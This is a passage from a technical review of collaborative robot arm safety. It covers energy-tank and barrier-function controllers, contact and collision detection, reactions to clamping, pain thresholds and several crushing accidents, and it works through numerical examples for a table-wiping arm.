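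Their guarantee covers the smoothed model, not real contact. To account for the difference, they derive an extra margin equal to the mass divided by the time step, multiplied by the range of possible speeds after contact. For the 3 kg arm, with a 1 ms step and a range of 0.25 m/s, the margin is 750 N, which is useless when the force limit is 40 N. They didn't test this extension, and all their results come from simulation.

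### Energy as the barrier

A barrier on kinetic energy limits impacts without a model of the surface. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, use h = K_max − K, where K is the arm's kinetic energy. If the motors already cancel gravity, the condition becomes

q̇ᵀτ ≤ α(K_max − K)

The left side is the power the motors supply. Torque appears after one differentiation, so the filter needs no second barrier. It also doesn't need the Coriolis terms.

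This filter intervenes only when the motors would otherwise supply more power than the condition allows, so its correction always removes energy. An arm that was passive without the filter therefore stays passive with it and needs no energy tank.

On the 10,000 N/m surface, a 40 N force limit corresponds to a kinetic energy cap of 0.08 J. The arm has 0.015 J of kinetic energy as it wipes at 0.1 m/s, so with α = 5 per second the motors may supply only 0.33 W. Wiping takes 1 W, so the filter would slow the arm even though its kinetic energy isn't rising. To avoid this, the designer can raise α to about 16 or include the external force in the condition, which requires a force sensor or a good estimate.

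Leaving out the outside force also means that the arm's energy can exceed the cap when a person pushes the arm along. Califano and colleagues show that if the energy settles at a constant value while the person supplies a power P, that value is P/α above the cap. A push of 2 W adds 0.4 J at α = 5 but only 0.04 J at α = 50. A higher α therefore keeps the energy closer to the cap, but a lower α gives smoother motion when nobody interferes.

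The paper reports that the filter was effective and robust in tests on a real seven-joint arm, which included a sudden loss of contact and a person adding energy by hand. But like an energy tank, the filter can't protect a hand from steady pressing.

### Energy tanks with barriers

A barrier can also replace the switch that shuts off an empty energy tank. Capelli, Secchi and Sabattini (2022), in *Passivity and Control Barrier Functions*, put the barrier on the tank's energy, which limits the power leaving the tank to η(E_t − ε), where E_t is the tank's energy, ε is its minimum and η is a positive constant. The limit shrinks smoothly to zero as the tank empties. With η = 5 per second, a tank 0.1 J above its minimum can release up to 0.5 W, while a tank 60 J above its minimum can release up to 300 W.

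Michel and colleagues add a power limit by giving the tank two states, its energy s and the rate ṡ at which that energy changes:

s̈ = k_f(u − ṡ)

The controller sends power −u to the arm, and ṡ follows u with a short lag. One barrier keeps ṡ above −P_max, and the other, which has relative degree two, keeps s above ε. A quadratic program finds the permitted power closest to the desired power, and the controller scales its force to match.

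Because of the lag, s isn't exactly the energy left in the tank. The tank is still passive if k_f exceeds P_max/ε, where P_max is the power limit and ε is the minimum energy level. With a 2 W limit and Michel and colleagues' value of k_f = 100 per second, ε must be above 0.02 J.

In a test of the design, a real arm pressed down with 10 N while moving sideways, then lost contact. Without the tank, the arm sped up until it hit the table. With 0.5 J available in the tank and a power limit of 0.6 W, it slowed down and stopped. When a tank ran out during a change of stiffness, a conventional tank with an abrupt switch had about twice the peak power of the new one.

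The smoothness also delays sudden starts. With the settings from these experiments, an arm that starts from rest with a 2 W limit is at first allowed to use only 0.14 W, and takes about 0.09 seconds to reach the 1 W needed for wiping.

In another test, the power limit varied from step to step to keep the arm's kinetic energy below 0.5 J. The energy stayed below 0.5 J, but the power briefly exceeded its limit a few times because the barriers are designed for a constant limit.

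### Whether a barrier filter can break passivity

A kinetic-energy barrier keeps a passive arm passive, but other barriers may not. *Passivity-Preserving Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2023) derives conditions under which a filter preserves passivity. *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers* (Califano, Zanella and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the power that a filter adds or removes. For an arm moving in one direction, this power is the filter's correction multiplied by the arm's velocity. The filter removes energy when the correction opposes the motion and adds energy when it points the same way.

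A force barrier can remove energy from the arm or add it. While the arm moves into the surface, the filter resists the motion and removes energy. If the force is already above its limit, the filter also pushes the arm outwards while it moves outwards, which adds energy. A correction of 10 N at 5 mm/s adds only 0.05 W, but even that means the proof of passivity no longer holds without a further check.

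The conflict with passivity is clearer when a barrier keeps the arm away from an approaching hand. A motionless 3 kg arm needs 0.06 J from its motors to back away at 0.2 m/s, even though nobody has touched it. Califano and colleagues don't consider added energy a fault in itself. They also design a barrier that keeps a system's energy above a minimum, which suits repeated movements such as walking.

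Where passivity matters, the designer can put it into the same program as the other limits. *Passivity-Based Decentralized Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Delays Using Control Barrier Functions* (2019) expresses passivity as a barrier that changes over time. In *Optimization-Based Controllers for Passivity and Safety Constraints*, Sweatland, Isaly and colleagues (2025) look for the set of controllers that satisfy both passivity and the limits on the system's state. In *A Machine Learning approach to passivity-preserving safety-critical control*, Maiani, Baldisseri and Pietrabissa (2026) apply neural networks to the problem.

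If no command satisfies every requirement, one must be relaxed. *An Optimization Approach for a Robust and Flexible Control in Collaborative Applications* (Benzi and Secchi, 2021) never relaxes passivity, because stable contact depends on it, but allows every barrier to be relaxed with a penalty. The harder a person pushes, the more the optimization prioritises yielding to the push over respecting the barriers. On a real arm, the method kept the tank's energy above its minimum while an operator pushed the arm towards an obstacle. The tank counts only energy that passes through the contact, so passivity never restricts the arm when it isn't touching anything.

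That order of priority is questionable for an arm that may press on a hand. If the program can relax the force limit, the arm could hurt the person at the table while remaining passive. Relaxing the wiping task first would be safer. If the tank also supplies the energy for motion in free air, the designer can reserve 0.06 J that the wiping task may not use, so that the arm can still back away when the rest of the tank is empty.

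## Telling intended contact from accidental collision

Pressing and friction together put about 22 N of force on the wiping arm the whole time it works. In *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026), a real arm reacted whenever the outside force exceeded 15 N. With that threshold, the wiping arm would stop as soon as it pressed properly. With a threshold of 60 N, it could work, but it would not react to a hand under the cloth, which raises the pressing force only to 45 N.

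The software therefore has to judge whether a contact is part of the task. Fraunhofer IFF's *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)* also distinguishes intended from accidental contact in risk assessment, but calls for the load on the person to be tolerable in both cases. Speed and force limits still have to protect a person's hand if the software mistakes it for the table.

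### Estimating contact torque without a force sensor

Many arms have no force sensor at the tool, and a sensor there would miss a push on the elbow. The software can instead compare the arm's actual motion with the motion its motors alone should produce. Solving the equation of motion directly for the external torque, τ_ext = JᵀF_ext, requires joint accelerations, which are very noisy when computed by differentiating measured positions twice.

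The momentum observer doesn't need accelerations. De Luca and Mattone presented it in 2003, and *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty* (2025) adapts it to robots that bend continuously. It tracks the arm's generalized momentum, p = M(q)q̇. Without friction, the equation of motion gives

ṗ = τ + τ_ext + Cᵀq̇ − g

The software knows or can calculate every term except τ_ext. It computes a residual r, with one component per joint:

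r(t) = K_O [p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ + Cᵀq̇ − g + r) ds]

K_O is a diagonal matrix of gains. Differentiating and substituting for ṗ leaves

ṙ = K_O(τ_ext − r)

Each component of r therefore follows the outside torque at its own joint, with a short lag. At a gain of 50 per second, when a torque is suddenly applied, r reaches 63% of its value after 20 ms and 90% after 46 ms.

Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, compared this observer with four other model-based methods and judged it the best overall. It still has three main sources of error:

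- **Friction.** If the software works out motor torque from electric current, friction in the gears looks like an outside torque. Torque sensors placed after the gears avoid most of this.
- **Payload.** Haddadin and colleagues fixed a 2.4 kg mass to an arm without telling the controller, and the estimated outside force was 23.5 N, the weight of the mass. By the same logic, a cloth that soaks up half a litre of water adds 5 N of apparent contact.
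- **Model and sensor errors.** Wrong link masses leave a residual even in free motion. In simulations, filtering and delay in the torque and velocity signals mattered most.

An engineer sets a threshold by recording the largest residual during contact-free motion and adding a margin. In one of Haddadin and colleagues' experiments, the thresholds ranged from 1.75 N·m at the weakest joints to 9 N·m at the strongest, and caused no false alarms. Ordinary wiping can load a joint with 10 N·m, which would trigger even the highest threshold.

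A higher gain shortens the lag but lets in more noise. Practical gains on the tested arm were between 25 and 75 per second. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) adds inertial sensors to ease this trade-off.

Cheap arms often lack both torque sensors and a good model. For such arms, *CoPRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on contact-free motion to predict the torque at each joint. The network's input excludes the latest three readings of the arm's state, because a contact would already have altered them and so shifted the prediction. Two arms each pushed stacks of books 45 times, against resistances of 1.5 to 5.5 N. The method detected 74.1% of pushes on one arm and 82.2% on the other.

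A detector based on a physical model found none on the first arm and 42.2% on the second. That comparison is weak because Zhu and colleagues used existing model parameters without measuring them on the arms, and the first arm's model omitted joint friction. Their own detector recognises contact of any kind, so it would also raise an alarm continuously during wiping.

### From detection to reaction

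Haddadin and colleagues divide the handling of a collision into seven phases:

1. Before the collision, the robot tries to avoid it or soften it.
2. Detection establishes that contact has happened.
3. Isolation finds the link and, if possible, the point of contact.
4. Identification estimates the size and direction of the force.
5. Classification decides whether the contact is accidental or intended, light or severe, brief or lasting.
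6. The robot reacts.
7. Afterwards, it resumes the task or gives it up.

Isolation uses the arm's structure to find which link was touched. A force on the fourth link, for example, can load only the first four joints, so the last joint whose residual exceeds its threshold identifies the link. When a person blocked a moving arm at its fourth link, the residuals at joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds, correctly identifying the fourth link. The residuals can also give the line along which the force acts, and the contact point is where that line meets the link's surface. With a 1 kg mass placed at six positions on an arm, the estimated contact point was off by 0.4 to 1.2 cm.

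The method assumes a single contact that pushes without twisting. This assumption fails during wiping if the person's elbow touches the robot's forearm while the cloth presses on the table, because the residual then combines both loads. Haddadin and colleagues note that joint measurements alone can't separate several contact forces. A force sensor between the arm and the cloth would help, since the software could subtract the cloth's load and attribute the rest to contact elsewhere. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) adds a sensor at the base of a robot leg for a similar reason, since two joint torques can't determine both the position of a contact in a plane and its two force components.

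### Deciding whether the contact belongs to the task

The simplest rule is to allow contact at the tool during the task and forbid it everywhere else. The "engage" mode in *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* works this way. Touch-sensitive skin makes the rule easier to apply. In normal wiping, for example, nothing should touch the forearm, so any contact the skin detects there can be treated as accidental. But the rule does not catch a person's hand under the cloth, because it allows contact at the tool, and skin there would already be under load from the wiping. *TaSA* (2026) addresses a further problem in robot hands, where two fingers that touch each other can produce the same signal as contact with an object.

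Another cue is how fast the force changes. Collisions usually change the residual faster than normal motion or model errors do, so a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes, makes hard impacts stand out. It would also remove the steady 20 N of wiping. However, a cloth that slides up onto a hand in a quarter of a second raises the force at only 100 N per second. A filter with a time constant of 20 ms reduces that to a signal of about 2 N, which is easily lost in noise. The cloth landing on the table would give a much larger signal.

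The software can also compare the measured force with the force the task should produce. Suppose an arm wiping a table should press with 20 N, and the software raises an alarm when the force differs from that by more than 10 N. If the cloth slides onto a hand 2.5 cm high, an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m sets off the alarm once the cloth has risen 1 cm. At 200 N/m, the full rise adds only 5 N, so the alarm never sounds. Lower stiffness protects the hand but makes it harder to detect. An arm that controls force directly presses with 20 N on both the hand and the table, so the 2.5 cm rise of the cloth is a better cue than force.

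Some learned policies now output the expected force themselves. In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026), the policy predicts positions and forces once a second. A detector compares the predicted and measured forces 50 times a second and requests human help when the two diverge. *FAWAM* (2026) uses a similar comparison ten times a second to correct the policy's remaining planned actions.

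In *MAIA*, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one network on normal runs to predict the images and forces that a policy's planned actions will produce. A second network uses those predictions to estimate whether anything abnormal will happen in the next 50 steps, or 1.7 seconds. Their data cover 2,852 runs of 18 contact tasks.

For wiping tasks in the training set, their monitor had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on abnormal and normal periods) of 74.3%, or 60.4% without force readings. If it was equally accurate on both kinds of period, the 74.3% version would wrongly flag about a quarter of normal periods, far too many for a safety stop. The monitor is more useful for choosing between actions. When it picked the least risky of eight plans from an unchanged policy, success at wiping rose from 46.7% to 66.7%. The wiping anomalies included lost contact and uneven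 pressure, but not contact with a person's hand.

Other classifiers are designed to identify what the robot has hit. In *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing*, Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm collide with a dummy arm, a PVC tube and aluminium bars. Their network used joint torques and tracking errors from around the moment of contact, and a majority vote over 15 successive predictions decided the class. It classified 91.11% of 90 live collisions correctly, including every contact with the dummy arm.

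| Work | What it detects | Detected | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hehli and colleagues | Dummy arm, as opposed to PVC or aluminium | 30 of 30 | 2 of 60 other contacts | About 0.23 s to classify |
| Zhu and colleagues, second arm | Any contact | 82.2% of pushes | 1.4% of contact-free time in the same motion | Within 0.5 s |
| Qiao and colleagues, familiar tasks | Abnormal contact | Lasting early warning for 46.4% of events | Rate not given | Median of 0.9 s in advance |

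With 30 successes in 30 trials, the miss rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Hehli and colleagues also reused the motions from training and kept every object fixed in place. A hand under a cloth would be a harder case, because the arm would already be in contact with the cloth and would sense the hand through it.

A robot that recognises it is touching a person still has to determine whether the contact is intended. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) uses a recurrent network, which processes readings in sequence, to separate accidental from intentional contact. The robot moves away if the contact is accidental and yields to the person's push if it is intentional.

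Cameras can identify the object a robot touches but can't measure how hard the robot presses on it. In *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a vision-language model checks images sampled from a finished run for collisions with anything except the target. The instructions for lifting a pot exclude contact with the pot, "no matter how firm", but count even a light touch as a collision if it moves another object. This check can help score training runs, but it comes too late to protect anyone. An overhead camera may also miss a hand under a cloth.

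### Power and tank level as cues

Contact power, the outside force times the arm's velocity, shows whether the arm is giving or receiving energy. During steady wiping, the arm loses energy to friction. A person who pushes the arm along adds energy, which raises the level of a tank that accepts it. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work that used a tank's level to infer human intent and decide whether the robot should follow its path or yield.

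They warn that soft surfaces, friction and clamping can produce power flows that look like human intent. Their 0.1 J allowance for human contact shows the difficulty. Suppose the cloth climbs 2.5 cm up a hand in a quarter of a second while pressing with 20 N. The hand lifts the arm with 2 W, which empties the allowance in about 0.05 seconds if the force-feedback gain is 1. Force control then fades, which protects the hand, but it would also fade if the cloth climbed the rim of a plate. If the cloth stays on the hand without rising further, no power flows in the pressing direction, so the allowance refills in about three seconds and the arm starts pressing again.

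Haddadin and colleagues demonstrated this blind spot with an observer that monitors energy instead of momentum. The observer missed both a push on a motionless arm and a push at right angles to the arm's motion. Wiping resembles the second case because the surface pushes up while the cloth moves sideways, so an energy observer would not detect the table's push either.

Motor power is a better cue for lost contact. In *Enabling passivity for Cartesian workspace restrictions* (Hjorth, Lachner and colleagues, 2024), a gripper pulled on a part with 62 N and then let go, and the energy in the controller's spring threw the arm past its target position. When the wiping cloth slips off the table, motor power likewise jumps as contact force drops. A person's push raises the contact force, so the two signals together can distinguish a push from lost contact.

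Tank power is harder to interpret when someone holds the arm almost still. Later in the same experiment, a person pushed parts of the arm against a software-enforced boundary. While the person held those parts against the boundary, the power changed direction at high frequency, so a single reading would have revealed little.

### Too late for the first peak

In the ISO collision model, the force peaks after a quarter of an oscillation:

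t_peak = (π/2)√(μ/k)

This time is about 4 ms for a free hand with a reduced mass of 0.5 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, compared with 10 ms for a trapped hand. It doesn't depend on the arm's speed.

Haddadin and colleagues measured the delay in a 2 m/s collision between a robot and the head of a crash-test dummy. The contact lasted about 10 ms, and the estimated torque started to rise noticeably only 5 ms after the contact force, because the arm's joints and links flexed first. In a collision with a free hand, the force would already have peaked by then.

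The observer's lag adds to this. If the wiping arm hits a free hand from the side at 0.25 m/s, the force peaks at 48 N, or 24 N·m at a joint half a metre away. Even with perfect sensors and a gain of 75 per second, the residual would be only 4 N·m at the peak and 7 N·m when the hand bounces clear, so it would never reach a threshold of 9 N·m. That blow is well within the standard's limits, but only the speed limit can protect against a harder one.

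A clamping contact lasts long enough for the robot to respond. In 30 trials, Škerlj and Haddadin drove an arm into a rigid surface at 0.09 to 0.26 m/s and switched off everything except gravity compensation when the force passed 15 N. The force first peaked well above 15 N, but the arm relieved it in 0.12 seconds on average.

Reaction time also depends on how quickly the software switches controllers. The standard control framework for ROS 2, a widely used open-source robot software set, took 210 ms on average to switch, compared with 0.01 ms for Škerlj and Haddadin's version. If the wiping arm's target moves at 0.1 m/s towards a hand that can't move away, a 210 ms delay adds 21 N. Škerlj and Haddadin also had the arm wipe a table with 10 N of force in a separate test, so the experiments don't show whether it could detect a hand while wiping.

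### Choosing a reaction

The safest reaction depends on what the arm has hit and whether the person can move away.

Stopping suits a collision in open space, but it can hold a trapped hand in place. Most of the squeezing force remains if the arm locks its brakes or the controller freezes its spring's target position. Moving the target to the arm's present position removes nearly all the force, because the spring is no longer stretched. But this soft stop takes more room. In Škerlj and Haddadin's tests at up to 75% of the joints' top speed, the joints overran by 0.08 radians on average, or 4 cm at half a metre from the joint.

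**Retracting** quickly ends a clamp against the table. One of Škerlj and Haddadin's reflexes moves the tool 9 cm away along the contact force. Because friction tilts that force, the wiping arm would rise 8 cm and move back 4 cm. This makes matters worse if someone is behind the arm, or if the hand is caught between two links and the retreat closes the gap. A robot can try to recognise such cases. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), a neural network distinguished clamping from collision in about 80% of test cases, which is a high error rate if the result decides which way the robot moves.

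**Going compliant** lets the person push the arm away. But with gravity compensation alone, only friction slows the arm, so it can coast into something else. An error in the payload weight also matters more. If the cloth is half a kilogram heavier than the value set in the controller, the arm sinks and rests on the hand with 5 N. A reflex that moves the joints in proportion to the estimated outside torque has a similar fault, because it responds to the extra weight as it would to a person pushing down. With Škerlj and Haddadin's gain, an arm reaching half a metre from the joint would descend at about 6 cm/s until something held it up.

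When the classification is uncertain, the wiping arm could first reduce its pressing force and slow down, then retract if the force or height still looks wrong. A false alarm would then briefly worsen the wiping instead of ending the job. Škerlj and Haddadin present five reflexes, all of which abandon the task, and leave gentler ones for future work.

The robot also needs a signal to resume. In their system, a person restarts the arm by pushing it with more than 10 N. This is convenient for an operator, but someone struggling to pull a hand free could easily push that hard by accident.

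## Clamping, slow crushing and other harms that energy limits miss

In July 1984, a hydraulic robot at a US die-casting company pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel safety pole. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute, describes how the robot stalled against his body and kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next machine heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. The operator had gone into cardiopulmonary arrest, and he died five days later. X-rays showed no damage to his bones or organs, and he had no outward signs of crushing. His family refused an autopsy, so the full cause is unknown, but the findings would fit steady pressure that stopped him breathing.

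Crushing accounts for most of the recorded deaths. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths. Machinery caught or compressed the person in 25 of them, and an object or piece of equipment struck the person in five. Most cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, which are far stronger than the wiping arm, and at least 24 happened during maintenance. The categories don't show how fast the machine was moving. OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a US government database, lists a later case from February 2024, in which a worker died of chest injuries after a robot arm crushed them.

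A stalled robot delivers no mechanical power, so neither an energy tank nor a power limit at the motors would have detected the robot pressing on the operator's chest.

The wiping arm can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose it traps a hand against the table, and the policy keeps lowering the target until the target is 10 cm past the point of contact. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the arm presses with 100 N. If the hand were rigid, the tank would lose nothing. If the hand has the ISO standard's stiffness of 75,000 N/m, it compresses by 1.3 mm and the tank loses about 0.07 J, or about 1% of an initial 6 J.

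Prolonging a squeeze takes no more energy from the tank once movement stops, because mechanical work is force times distance. A hand under a steady 100 N absorbs the same 0.07 J in one second as in ten minutes. Zanella and colleagues suggest that energy thresholds combine force and duration, and so capture the load of a sustained contact, but this is true only while something moves.

*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* showed that stiffening the spring at standstill also draws no energy from the tank until the arm moves. With the target 10 cm past the hand, a policy that raises the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m therefore raises the force from 30 to 100 N while drawing almost no energy. If the hand then slips out, a power limit would slow the arm's lunge, but only after the hand had been squeezed.

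### Slow crushing

Energy and power limits restrict an arm that moves as it presses, but only slightly at the values that suit contact tasks. The filter in the maze study had an energy budget of 6 J and a power limit of 0.5 W. The budget allows a force of 200 N over 3 cm, and the power limit allows that force at 2.5 mm/s. The arm could therefore push with 200 N for 12 seconds without exceeding either limit, although the standard's limit for sustained force on a hand is 140 N.

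A real hand would resist before the arm had moved 3 cm. In the ISO collision model, the force reaches 140 N when the tissue has been compressed by 1.9 mm and has absorbed 0.13 J. The 6 J budget is 46 times that energy. The power limit helps slightly more, because an arm that starts from rest needs at least 0.26 seconds to deliver 0.13 J at 0.5 W. A fast control loop could react in that time, but it would need a signal other than the tank's level.

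In the maze study's training runs, smaller energy budgets generally went with fewer violations of the 40 N force limit, and there were none when the researchers added a power limit. This suggests that energy limits also restrain force, but the drop may partly reflect how the researchers counted violations. Each training episode ended at its first violation of any kind, so a policy that broke an energy limit early had no chance to press too hard later in that episode.

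### Counting the energy in the spring

Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues (2021), in *Energy budgets for coordinate invariant robot control in physical human–robot interaction*, offer a reply to the standstill problem. Like Raiola and colleagues, they count the energy in the controller's virtual spring as well as the energy of the arm's motion. A limit E on the total then also limits the force of a spring of stiffness K:

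F ≤ √(2KE)

A motionless arm can now reach its limit, because the energy stored in the stretched spring counts toward it. The limit applies to the energy held at any moment, not the total used, so a wipe doesn't reach it just by lasting a long time. Zanella and colleagues describe another controller that uses the spring's stored energy as a separate indicator of the contact force after an impact.

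How well this protects a hand depends on the stiffness:

| Stiffness (N/m) | Highest force with 6 J in the spring (N) | Energy in the spring at 140 N (J) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 9.8 |
| 5,000 | 245 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 346 | 1.0 |

A 6 J energy budget keeps the force below 140 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m but not at 5,000 N/m. If the policy chooses its own stiffness, the designer has to set the budget for the highest value it can choose. With a maximum of 5,000 N/m, the budget is 2 J, which limits the force to 28 N when the policy works at 200 N/m. That is enough for wiping, but a task that required 50 N would need a stiffer spring.

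The method also covers only forces that come from a spring. A policy that directly commands a downward force of 200 N stores no energy in the controller, so the budget doesn't limit it. For the same reason, the budget doesn't limit the force from a heavy tool resting on a hand or from an arm that locks its brakes during a clamp.

### Force caps, release and gaps

In a slow clamp, almost nothing accelerates, so the force on the hand is close to the force the controller commands, apart from joint friction and errors in cancelling the arm's weight. A cap on the commanded force therefore works well here, although it can't prevent the peak of an impact. The wiping arm needs about 22 N for pressing and friction together, so a designer could cap the total at 25 N. The cap should come after every other layer, so that nothing can raise the force again.

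For an arm driven by a virtual spring, Luo and colleagues' cap on target distance also limits the force, provided the stiffness has a maximum. At 1,000 N/m, the cap would be 2.5 cm for a 25 N limit. The cap must apply to the straight-line distance, because if the software limits each of the three axes to 2.5 cm separately, the target can be 4.3 cm away along the diagonal and the force can reach 43 N.

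How hard the spring can pull also depends on where the software measures each step from. If the maze study's 3 cm steps along two axes start from the arm's actual position, the spring can pull with at most 42 N in the horizontal plane, even at maximum stiffness. If they start from the previous target, a policy that keeps pushing against a wall can stretch the spring further with every command.

None of these limits controls how long the squeeze lasts, and the pain data are of little use for judging long ones. In the pinching tests by Behrens and colleagues, the subject could make the device recoil at once with a hand-held switch, which a person trapped by a robot does not have. The limits from those tests therefore describe a squeeze that ends when it starts to hurt.

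The robot therefore has to let go, and going limp may not be enough. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* compares reactions to clamping at 0.05 m/s, with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m. The robot ended the contact by actively moving away, but not by switching to a weightless mode. Combining the retreat with another reaction slowed the release.

A robot that can't reliably detect a clamp can still limit how long one lasts. For example, the wiping arm could lift its cloth clear of the table every few seconds, regardless of its sensor readings. This would slow the work a little, but a person could pull a hand out during the next lift.

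Bystanders also need a way to free someone. In the 1984 accident, co-workers struggled with the robot's hand-held programming device and gave up. The director of manufacturing then freed the operator using one from another robot. The cap on target distance would let a person slowly lift the wiping arm off a hand against about 25 N, because the target would follow the arm upwards. Without it, the spring would pull harder the further they lifted.

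Designers can also remove places where a robot could trap someone. The pole in the 1984 accident was meant to restrict the arm's movement if it went out of control, but NIOSH warns that such posts can create pinch points large enough for a person. The safety rail also had openings 81 and 48 cm wide, which the company later closed with a fence. An arm that shares a table with people can't be fenced off, but its designer can choose postures that leave room for a hand between the forearm and the table, and between the elbow and the wall. The cloth has to touch the table, so a hand under it depends on the force cap and the release for protection.

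### Points, edges and heat

A force cap that suits a soft pad may not suit a tool. The 20 N force produces a pressure of 1 N/cm² under the cloth pad but 2,000 N/cm² under a screwdriver tip with an area of 1 mm², even though the arm's energy and power are the same. Behrens and colleagues report that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on a collaborative robot's surface, but many tasks involve edged tools or parts.

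To find out what such contacts do, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped aluminium shapes onto pig claws and chicken drumsticks, which stood in for human hands. They ran 468 tests at speeds of 0.2 to 2.0 m/s. The specimens lay on a support, like a hand on a table. The table gives the average force in tests that cut the skin, with the spread:

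| Shape | Pig claw (N) | Chicken drumstick (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 90° wedge | 1,279 ± 772 | 93 ± 27 |
| Pointed corner | 496 ± 391 | 78 ± 18 |
| Sheet 1.5 mm thick | 860 ± 448 | 94 ± 0 |

The average forces for chicken are all below the standard's 140 N limit for a hand, while those for pig are far above it. Neither animal is a close match for a human hand, because heat treatment during slaughter toughens pig skin, and chicken skin is thinner than the skin on the back of the hand. Kirschner and colleagues ran only three tests under each condition and did no statistical analysis. The results are a reason not to rely on a blunt-contact limit for an edged tool, but they don't provide a new limit for people.

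The researchers then used the data to choose speeds for a real arm that held a screwdriver or a thin circuit board. The arm trapped pig claws against a wooden wall at 0.1 or 0.2 m/s, with a reflected mass below 2 kg. In 29 hits on the bone, it left 21 imprints but no cuts or deeper injuries. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that contact with edged objects without causing open wounds seems feasible below 0.5 m/s, and at up to 1 m/s if the arm and its load are light enough.

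These tests used straight blows, and the researchers say slicing contact needs further study. Wiping is a slicing motion, so an arm holding a scraper instead of a cloth could press the edge into a hand with 20 N and drag it sideways at 0.1 m/s while its power stayed within the normal range for wiping.

In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), Kirschner, Yang and Elshani used two pendulums to represent a robot and a hand that is free to move. With pig feet as substitutes for human hands, the likelihood of injury differed distinctly between the finger and the back of the hand.

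Heat and chemicals can injure someone with hardly any force. A soldering iron resting on skin burns it while delivering no mechanical power, and a cloth soaked in caustic cleaner can burn a hand however gently the robot presses. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover hazards from loads such as molten metal, acids and bases, according to ISO's summary of the standard (ISO, 2025), so the designer has to assess them separately.

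### When the filter shuts down

A filter can itself cause harm when its tank runs out. The arm may fall if the filter also cuts the torque that cancels gravity, or if the power fails. A 3 kg mass that falls 10 cm lands at 1.4 m/s. By the ISO collision model, it would hit a trapped hand with a peak force of about 660 N, more than twice the limit for a brief blow.

A foundry accident in Britain shows why loss of power isn't automatically safe. *Aluminium manufacturer fined £300,000 after worker crushed* (2025), from HSE, the national workplace safety regulator, describes a non-robotic 1.5-tonne hydraulic arm that carried molten metal. In May 2023 its hydraulics failed, and the arm fell on a man kneeling in a mould below. Its surface was probably about 100°C. A safety bar should have stopped the fall but was not fit for purpose. Colleagues relieved the pressure on him after three minutes by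 lowering the floor of the mould, but lifting the arm took another 19 minutes. The company now has workers do this job with the arm already lowered.

Brakes that lock when the power fails would stop a raised arm from falling, but they would also prevent a trapped hand from getting free. For the wiping arm, a counterweight slightly heavier than the arm could solve both problems by lifting the arm off the table when it lost power. The arm would have to rise slowly and stay clear of anyone leaning over it.

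The maze study's filter has a different weakness. The researchers intend it to stop the stiffness from rising when the tank is empty, but their formula holds the stiffness constant, so it would also block a request to soften the spring. If the tank ran out at 1,000 N/m with a hand under the tool, the policy could no longer reduce the force by lowering the stiffness. A passivity filter doesn't need to block this, because softening a stretched spring only removes energy.

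Grippers need their own limits. A tank that counts power at the arm's joints leaves out the power of the motor that closes the gripper. If the gripper closes on someone's finger with 70 N, it does a little work as it closes and none while it holds on. Opening it automatically would free the finger, but in other situations would drop what the robot is carrying.

If the gripper drops a 2 kg pan from half a metre above the table, the pan lands with about 10 J, enough for a peak force of about 1,200 N on a trapped hand in the ISO model. The motors supplied that energy when they lifted the pan, but many filters leave out the torque that cancels gravity, so they never subtract this energy from the tank. A gripper should therefore keep hold of a heavy object when the arm stops, and open only if its own sensors suggest that it has caught a person.

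Limits based on human pain also don't protect fragile objects. Suppose a glass has a stiffness of 100,000 N/m and cracks at 50 N. It absorbs only 0.0125 J before it cracks, less than a tenth of the energy that the ISO model allows for sustained contact with a trapped hand. Brittle objects tend to be stiff, so they break after absorbing very little energy. A force cap based on tests of the object protects it better.

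### People outside the data

The limits for people are based on tests of a narrow group. The Mainz study covered only healthy adults, and *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) covered only men. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) covered 40 men and 29 parts of the body. The average force at which pain began ranged from 24 N at the most sensitive part to 107 N at the least sensitive. The wiping arm's normal 20 N is close to the lowest average, which had a standard deviation of 17 N, so some of the men probably felt pain well below 20 N.

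*Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, a review of robots that help patients exercise, concludes that the ISO limits may suit therapists but not children, elderly people or patients. It also notes that the limits apply only to accidental contact, and that researchers know little about how much force is acceptable when a robot stays in contact with a patient. Zanella and colleagues add that long or repeated contact can strain joints and muscles, a risk that current standards don't address.

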